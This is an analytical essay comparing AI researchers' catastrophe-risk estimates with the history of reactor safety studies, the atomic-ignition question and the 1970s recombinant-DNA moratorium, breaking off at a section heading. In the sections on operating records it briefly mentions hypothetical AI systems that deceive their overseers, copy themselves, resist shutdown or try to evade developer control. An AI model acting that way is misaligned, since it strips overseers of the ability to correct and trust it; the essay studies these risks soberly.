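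Grace's reply answers the charge of bad faith better than it answers Dietterich, because an honest team can still lose respondents who dislike its questions. Among those who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 58% gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. Another 492 people opened the survey but left without answering anything. Counting all of them as below 5%, the most extreme case, would lower the share to 49%. Mitchell's suspicion about junior researchers has some support, since highly cited authors answered less often. But 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations also gave 5% or more, as did 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

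No such calculation covers people who never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts invited them to explain why, but only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of the 12 worried about how others would use the results, for example to argue for slowing AI down.

An earlier survey had a clearer case of refusal on principle. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to answer questions about machines that could do most human jobs, and 170 replied (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Unlike ESPAI's invitation, Müller and Bostrom's mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so sceptics knew of that connection when they declined.

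Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 of the people who hadn't replied, and three answered. These three did not expect human-level machines any later than the average for their groups, but three answers are weak evidence, and the other 25 people still didn't reply.

That survey shows how uneven response rates can change an average. At two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% of the participants replied, and their mean probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 24%. Only 10% of the members of a Greek AI association replied, and their mean was 6%. The overall mean was 18%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who replied, lowers it to about 12%. Even this lower figure assumes that the people in each group who didn't reply agreed with those who did, which was clearly false in Dreyfus's case.

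### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect came from an experiment on the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two formats. One asked for a percentage, while the other first showed examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers in the second format were lower by a factor of almost a million. A change that large would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

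Either the new answer format or the added examples could have caused this. People who answer in percentages may think only of whole numbers, so that 1% seems like the smallest possible risk. Someone who has just read the example about lightning already has a tiny probability in mind. Karger's team made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that many people have no firm number in mind for such events and construct one from cues in the question.

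Grace gives several reasons why this isn't a serious problem for ESPAI. A researcher whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to type a whole number, should type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and they can't all have been trying to express a minuscule risk. If exposure to other small risks lowered estimates, people who had thought more about AI risk should give lower numbers, but they gave somewhat higher ones. AI Impacts also knows of only one experiment that has found the effect.

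The first of these arguments is convincing if respondents were rounding a real estimate, but less so if they had none to round. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers on other subjects. ESPAI asked some of them for the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely such machines were by certain dates. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. The forecast was 2047 when the survey asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when it asked about automating all occupations, though the two ought to be nearly the same thing. These differences in wording changed the expected wait by a factor of two to four, which is large but far less than a factor of a million.

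Nobody seems to have tried Karger's experiment on AI researchers, so comparisons with nuclear power remain particularly uncertain. The Reactor Safety Study calculated odds of one in millions, while AI experts usually give percentages. The LEAP experts' lower figure for a global catastrophe was about 2,700 times as high per year as the reactor study's figure for its worst accident. If answering in odds lowered experts' estimates by even a hundredth of the factor by which it lowered the graduates', that ratio would fall below one. But an effect of that size would also turn a 5% answer into about 1 in 200,000, and it is hard to believe that researchers who wrote 20% or 50% meant anything so small.

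### Worries that researchers name unprompted

ESPAI's questions mentioned extinction. The University College London survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, instead asked researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Responsible AI UK reports that only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Another 4% mentioned alignment or control, and 1% mentioned disempowerment. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, and hype, at 5.1%, also came up more often than existential risk.

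Only 3.4% of respondents in the UCL survey named existential risk. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, since the probability people give to a disaster can differ from how much they worry about it. The answers on misinformation also suggest how much the question format matters. When ESPAI gave respondents a list of possible problems, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 8.8% named misinformation in the UCL survey. Not naming a risk is therefore poor evidence that a respondent thinks it negligible, and this applies to existential risk as much as to misinformation.

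The UCL survey also had a weaker sample. According to AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, the UCL survey had a 4% response rate and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed responses. At that rate, the share of all invited researchers who would have named existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered.

Among ESPAI respondents who were asked where people's concerns about future AI risks come from, 55% thought the concerns came to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. If many of the same respondents give extinction a 5% chance, their estimates reflect uncertainty more than fear.

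### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the highest figures depend on a broad definition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and can revise them after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies took no new measures. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%, and even false information reached 12.8%.

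"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as privacy or democratic norms. Cybercrime losses at the rate reported to the FBI in 2025 would exceed $100 billion over five years. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore expect AI-assisted fraud to meet the financial threshold without causing any deaths.

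Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the thresholds could move some risks above or below 10%. They also point out that participants in forecasting tournaments, where the threshold was about 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the highest of those estimates.

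This gap has other causes besides the definition. The tournaments took place earlier, and the Delphi panel was a different group of people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists bank risk managers and national government policymakers among the panel's members, as well as university researchers and AI safety institute staff. The Delphi results are also means, which a few very worried panel members could have raised. High answers had a similar effect in ESPAI, where the mean was three times the median.

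ESPAI also has a problem of definition because it asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and disempowerment need not kill anyone. Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations and says some respondents described outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance of wiping out humanity were therefore wrong, or at least overstated what the researchers had said.

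### How much of the alarm measurement could explain

The definition of catastrophe and the use of means probably explain much of the gap between the forecasting tournaments' figures and the far higher ones from the Delphi panel (10% to 20%) and ESPAI (16.2%). ESPAI's figure is the average answer and does not represent a typical researcher's view.

The 5% median is harder to attribute to sampling or wording, but it could still be too high by a factor of two or more. In 2019 another team put ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences, and Grace and colleagues report a median of 2% for the "extremely bad" outcome. About a fifth of the researchers invited took part. If the people who didn't answer ESPAI were much less worried than those who did, the true median in 2023 might also have been 1% or 2%. It could instead be higher than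 5%, since the version of the question that mentioned loss of control produced a median of 10%, and researchers educated in Asia, who gave higher numbers, were under-represented.

However, nonresponse can't account for all the worried researchers. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, or more than 1,000 people, gave the "extremely bad" one at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who didn't respond would have put the chance at zero, this group would still make up between 5% and 6% of everyone the survey reached. Only a wording effect could reduce that share to zero, and it would have to be far larger than any found so far among AI experts.

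## The missing operating record

If many AI insiders really do put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10%, one explanation is that they have no experience that could bring the number down. Inside an AI lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The argument goes like this:

1. Experience of running a technology limits how high its accident rate can plausibly be.
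2. Nuclear and chemical engineers had such experience when they judged their industries safe.
3. Nobody has run the AI systems that insiders fear most.
4. So AI experts, unlike the engineers, can't rule out a high probability of catastrophe.

The statistical part of this argument is sound. The historical part is weaker, because reactor experts were confident long before they had much experience.

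### What a safe record can establish

Suppose every reactor has the same chance, p, of a serious accident each year, and that accidents are independent. The chance of n reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without an accident is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. If we reject every value of p that would have given the observed accident-free run less than a 5% chance, the highest value left is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data*, an article on absent observations, credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

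For 500 accident-free reactor-years, the upper limit is 3/500, or 0.6% a year, though the true rate could be a thousand times lower. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million a year, 100 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without an accident. Drug safety specialists use the same rule, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, because a drug may have a side effect that no patient in the trial suffered.

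With no experience, n is zero and there is no ceiling. People's estimates are then what they believed beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. A worried analyst might have a prior equivalent to having seen one accident in two reactor-years, which puts the risk at 50% a year. A confident colleague's prior might be equivalent to one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, or 0.1% a year. Their estimates differ by a factor of 500. After both watch 500 reactor-years pass without an accident, the worried analyst has one accident in 502 reactor-years and the confident one has one in 1,500, so their estimates differ by a factor of only about three.

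A shared operating record thus moves people with different priors toward similar risk estimates. Without one, we should expect their estimates to stay far apart, and those of AI insiders do range from 5% or less to 70%.

### Doubt about one's own calculation

Engineers who lack a record can still calculate a risk from what they know about the parts of a system. But their result is the probability of an accident if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the full probability as:

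P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound. Suppose a model estimates the risk at one in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.9, or almost nothing. The second is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so the total is about 1%, roughly 10,000 times the model's estimate. Refining the model until its estimate fell to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

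Errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Even in a mature science, and with a dangerous experiment, weapons physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium reacted in ways their model had neglected.

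The chance that a risk analysis is flawed affects the comparison between nuclear power and AI. In their main example, Ord and colleagues take a report that puts a risk at one in a billion, and assume a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if so. This raises the risk to just over one in a million. The Reactor Safety Study also gave one in a billion, per reactor per year, for its worst accident. With the same correction, 100 reactors would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of such an accident each year. The LEAP experts' lower figure would then be less than three times the reactor figure, instead of 2,700 times. The correction is only an illustration, but much of the gap could exist because the reactor analysts reported a model's output, while an AI expert who gives a p(doom) has presumably tried to allow for being wrong.

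Doubt about an argument can also lower a risk estimate. If an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the risk is only 10%, the overall estimate falls to about 90%.

The total depends heavily on how great the risk would be if the argument were wrong. In the one-in-a-million example, lowering that risk from 10% to 1 in 1,000 lowers the total from 1% to about 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what this risk is for particle colliders. There isn't even a generally accepted model of AI catastrophe, so a person's estimate depends almost entirely on how dangerous they thought AI was before seeing a good argument either way.

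### Reactor experts were confident before they had experience

In 1950 a US reactor safety committee was alarmed to learn that a reactor might run out of control more violently than anyone had imagined. Its members said that proof that the probability of such an accident was one in a million would settle their concerns. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric, the contractor at the government's Hanford reactors, couldn't supply that proof because operating experience and computing power were too limited.

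Seven years later a study for Congress found that an accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. The first full-scale US civilian nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not start up until December of that year, so these experts had almost no record of commercial operation.

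In the mid-1960s the AEC sought better estimates and got two sets. The first was based on the limited operating data available and gave an upper limit of one major accident in 500 years of operation. The second combined judgment with data on failures and ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. Even the highest figure in the second set was 200,000 times lower than the limit in the first. We should expect disagreement this large where there is little experience. AEC staff considered the estimates useless and the commission didn't publish them, but the belief that the chance was one in a million persisted.

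The experts were calm largely because they trusted the design. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until 1966 they had counted on the containment building to hold in the radioactivity, whatever happened to the reactor. They then realised that the core of a new, larger reactor might melt through its vessel and breach the containment. After that, Weinberg wrote, they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

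The resulting estimates differed widely. General Electric estimated the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. About 50 commercial plants were then operating in the United States, and reactors of the types the study covered had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, the meltdown rate could still have been as high as 1.5% per reactor per year, or one or two meltdowns a year among 100 reactors.

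The study put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, 300 times lower than that ceiling. To support the figure by operating experience alone, the industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt.

Rasmussen's team had only 200 reactor-years of operation to draw on, so it used experience with reactor parts to reach its estimate of one in 20,000. The team started with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and drew an "event tree" that branched on whether each safety system worked. For each system, it drew a "fault tree" that traced the system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had seen many pumps fail, so the team could estimate how often such failures happened and combine those rates into the probability of a meltdown, which nobody had seen.

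Multiplying failure rates is only valid if the failures are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, illustrates this with the Fukushima nuclear complex, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion, but the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 at once.

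Rasmussen's team knew about such common causes but struggled to measure them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) examined the team's estimate of one in a billion for the failure of three adjacent control rods. The team had made one very optimistic model and one pessimistic one, then taken the midpoint of their results on a logarithmic scale. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million.

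Lewis and colleagues thought the study's stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, but couldn't tell whether its core-melt estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission accepted their findings. Its policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and called the study's estimate of overall risk unreliable. The commission also told its staff to note how hard it is to be confident in estimates well below the values set by experience.

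The study was less reassuring than its director, Rasmussen, had expected, although critics still saw it as too reassuring. In May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, he told the AEC that the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences was one in a million. The 1974 draft put the chance of any core melt at one in 17,000. The main dangers turned out to be small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause, rather than the dramatic accidents designers had prepared for.

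### What later accidents showed

Two months after the commission's statement, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that WASH-1400 had named both as significant contributors to the risk. WASH-1400 had been right about how a meltdown might happen, even though its probabilities were shaky.

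One meltdown doesn't prove the probabilities were too low. In a later review of accident statistics, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at US plants of this general type. If the true rate were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident over that many reactor-years would be about 17%.

The worldwide record looks worse. Raju counted eight reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,906. A rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years would have produced about one. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Manufacturers had calculated rates of about one per 1.4 million and one per two million reactor-years for newer designs. Raju argues that the record rules out such figures even if safety has improved exponentially. A former chairman of India's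 Atomic Energy Commission had put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity", but Raju found India's operating record too short to support any strong claim.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disputes the use of world averages. It argues that past accidents are a guide to future ones only if the plants are "exchangeable", meaning they have the same design and run under the same conditions. Calculated accident rates differ more than tenfold between plants even within the United States.

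Analysts also disagree about whether operators have learned from accidents. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near misses, mainly at Western reactors, and found major improvements since Three Mile Island and recent rates close to the calculated ones. Even at the time of the Lewis review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which described work for the US power industry's research institute, argued that WASH-1400's results were probably too pessimistic.

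The calculations for US reactors may therefore have been about right, but nobody could have known this from experience in 1957, or even in 1975. Reactor experts became confident when the operating record was too short to justify their confidence.

### A long record in the chemical industry

Chemical engineers had been running plants for much longer, but even they had little direct evidence about the largest accidents. For comparison with reactors, WASH-1400 estimated that a toxic gas release would kill 100 or more people once in 100 years, and 1,000 or more once in 1,000 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3,000 years without a release that killed 1,000 or more to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such releases was no higher than estimated.

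In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster showed that the industry's worst accidents could be far larger than the leaks it usually had. It did not refute the American estimate, since a plant in another country, under different management, might have a different accident rate.

Nuclear accidents vary in size in a similar way. According to Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, Fukushima did more damage than all the other accidents combined. An analyst who averaged the damage from earlier accidents would have badly underestimated how much damage the next one could do. Long experience is therefore good evidence about common accidents, but much poorer evidence about the rare ones that do most of the harm.

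### What a billion users have tested

AI does have a very large operating record for harms that could affect one user at a time. More than a billion people use it, and there are many documented failures, such as chatbots inventing legal cases that lawyers then cited in court. If a particular kind of serious harm had never occurred in a billion uses, we could be fairly sure it was extremely rare.

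Having many users does not help rule out a global catastrophe, because a catastrophe would happen to all of them at once. If a billion people use AI for a year without one, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of three catastrophes per billion user-years, which for a billion users is still three a year. What matters is how many years there have been in which a catastrophe could have happened, and there have been only a few since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact calculation shows that four years without a catastrophe exclude only risks above about 53% a year.

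Even this assumes that future AI will resemble present AI. Engineers can estimate the risk that a new dam will fail because they have seen many others filled for the first time. Slovic and colleagues report that about one in 300 failed. There is no similar record for AI systems more capable than people. Axios lists dangers including systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist being shut down. If a chatbot without these abilities served a billion people safely, that would not show whether a system with them would be safe.

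Reactor engineers faced a smaller version of this problem in 1966. The containment buildings they had trusted at small reactors might not hold the molten core of a large one, so the safe operation of small reactors was poor evidence about the new danger. AI developers also keep replacing their systems with more powerful ones, so by the time a model has been in use for a few years, people are worried about its successors. Axios describes large gains in autonomy and hacking ability within a single year.

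Experience with current AI systems still provides some evidence about the risk. A researcher who expected today's chatbots to cause a catastrophe has good reason to reconsider. Near misses can also be informative, as they have been for reactors. An obvious example would be an AI system that tried to evade its developers' control. But nuclear analysts can use a near miss to estimate the probability of a meltdown because they know which other systems would have had to fail before the core melted. AI researchers have no comparably accepted account of the steps between a deceptive model and a global catastrophe.

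The median probability that researchers in ESPAI gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, although far more people were using AI by then. If the lack of an operating record were the main source of alarm, estimates should fall as relevant experience builds up. Researchers may have thought the new experience irrelevant to the systems they feared, or their estimates may never have depended much on experience.

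### Extinction could never appear in the record

Reactor analysts can learn from meltdowns because people survive to count them, but nobody would be left to record human extinction. Suppose there were 1,000 inhabited planets, and on each one AI had a 50% chance every year of killing everyone. After four years, about 60 planets would still be inhabited, and the people on each would see a perfect safety record.

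Particle physicists ran into this difficulty when they assessed a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. They argued that natural cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was not enough to show that such collisions were safe, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. AI researchers have no similar natural record to use, because they know of no other planet where anyone has built AI.

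Humanity's survival so far may still be some evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than a record of reactors running safely, because people would have lived to see a reactor fail. This problem is much smaller for a global catastrophe as the forecasting studies define it, because if AI killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could record it.

### Why uncertainty alone does not give 10%

The lack of a record explains why AI insiders disagree so widely, but not why so many of them give figures like 5% or 10% instead of one in a million. Every new technology starts without a record, and specialists don't give each one a 5% chance of ending humanity, so a high estimate also requires some reason to expect harm.

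*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* because neither NASA nor AI developers had large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that people managing risks often have to use rough, contested expert judgments. Shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a crew, too few to rule out a risk of about 12% per flight. But the engineers who warned against the launch were alarmed by the cold weather rather than the small sample. They feared it would stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and they had already seen damage to seals on earlier flights. The reactor experts of 1957 had even less experience than NASA, yet they were calm because they believed that containment would work.

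Some AI insiders give high estimates because they expect AI to improve itself faster than people can understand or control. Hubinger, the alignment lead at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. If that is right, AI has no equivalent of the containment building that reassured the early reactor experts. Someone who expects developers to find a way to control such systems, or doubts that AI will ever become so powerful, can give a far lower estimate, also without an operating record to base it on.

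These numbers also rely heavily on expert judgment. Lewis and colleagues accepted the subjective probabilities in WASH-1400 because most were for single steps in an accident and came from engineers familiar with that kind of event. Nobody had given a subjective probability for an entire core melt. The reviewers thought major errors were likely only where there was no experience at all. A p(doom) is a subjective probability for an entire catastrophe, given by people who have never seen one like it, so it could be badly wrong in either direction.

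The missing record also cannot explain why one group is more alarmed than another, since everyone lacks it. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts in the 2022 tournament had experience of superintelligent AI, yet the superforecasters gave much lower risk estimates and relied more on base rates from other kinds of events.

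## Scientists who feared their own fields

AI researchers are not the first technology experts to raise an alarm about their own field. Physicists building the first atomic bomb wondered whether it would set fire to the atmosphere, and some later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and in 2024 another group of biologists warned against creating a new kind of bacterium. These cases are well documented, but nobody seems to have compiled base rates for how often scientists have feared that their own work would cause a disaster and how those fears turned out.

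### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If enough nuclei fused, they might heat the neighbouring air until it reacted too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

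Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division, described what happened next in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought it was a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this.

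The Germans apparently had a similar worry. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet that might turn into a glowing star.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. A reaction can spread through the air only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates:

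- The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei fuse and how much energy each reaction releases.
- The loss comes mainly from hot electrons, which give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used the more dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain, for example that every sufficiently violent collision between nuclei caused a reaction. At every temperature, the heated air still lost more energy than the reactions released. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have had to burn more than 1,000 tonnes of nuclear fuel with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

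LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is unclear whether the physicists used exactly this reasoning before the test, although Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. LA-602 argues that the danger of igniting the air was negligible, but ends by conceding a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It calls for further work because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

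### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for this risk, three in a million, may have been the highest chance Compton would accept rather than an estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in *American Weekly*. He reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

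Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced the probability attributed to Compton. LA-602 gives no probability, nor any result that would let a reader derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. In the 1970s, Bethe had instead said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks a simple misunderstanding is unlikely, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article. Later writers have confused the figure further. Horgan, for example, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

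Bethe told Horgan that Compton kept worrying that the atmosphere might ignite, and that he had seen neither Bethe's calculation nor Konopinski's better one. So the insider who worried longest was a senior manager who had not read the technical work. Bethe, who had done some of that work, worried at Trinity only that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, was annoyed at first, but according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. The chemist James Conant, surprised by how long the flash lasted, thought for a moment that the atmosphere really had caught fire.

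The worry came back in 1946, when the US Navy planned to explode a bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, asked whether the sea might ignite. According to Wellerstein, Bridgman was mostly afraid that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had relied on flimsy arguments. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. The sea would burn only if it contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone exploded a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

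### Atomic weapons in the hands of states

Physicists could not rule out nuclear war in the same way. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the danger of a hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why the sea would not ignite, and added that there was an immeasurably greater danger that nations would go to war with atomic weapons before they had learned to settle their differences.

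Leo Szilard feared the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and at first that fear led him to promote building it. He thought Germany might build one first and wanted the United States to act, so in August 1939 he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that the Einstein letters stressed the German government's ties to the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker, who would know that such a weapon was possible.

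In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Szilard and six colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and wreck the chance of international control. The group proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence answered that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition urging restraint. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

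After the United States and the Soviet Union had both developed hydrogen bombs, the fear grew to include human extinction. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, including the physicist Percy Bridgman, warned that a war with such weapons might end the human race. It claimed that experts' opinions depended on how much they knew, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". The manifesto cited no survey to support this, and Edward Teller, who knew as much about hydrogen bombs as anyone, was their leading advocate.

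Eighty years of experience have not settled the question. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the rule of three, 81 years without an attack rule out only an annual risk above about 3.7%. The risk also changes with governments and their arsenals, so a decade without an attack is limited evidence about the next one. The *Bulletin*'s Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close its editors and advisers think the world is to catastrophe, stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, two in 1953 and 17 in 1991. They moved it in response to weapons tests and treaties, rather than steadily back with each year that passed without an attack.

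### The biologists who stopped their experiments

The biologists who first combined DNA from different species worried about accidents. In 1971 the Stanford University laboratory of the biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called Berg because he feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg told Discover that he was annoyed and at first told Pollack to go to hell. He then realised he could not be sure the experiment was safe, and held it back.

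By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique much easier. Other scientists began asking for materials, some for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, acknowledged that, with little experimental data, they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed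 the moratorium, although many scientists protested.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They spent days disagreeing about risks that nobody could measure. On the last night, lawyers told them they could be personally liable for an accident. By the next morning the organisers had drafted a plan to resume the research under precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, and nearly everyone accepted it.

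The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. They also added biological containment as a second barrier, which meant that for some experiments scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At the strictest level of biological containment, they had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

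### How the alarm about DNA faded

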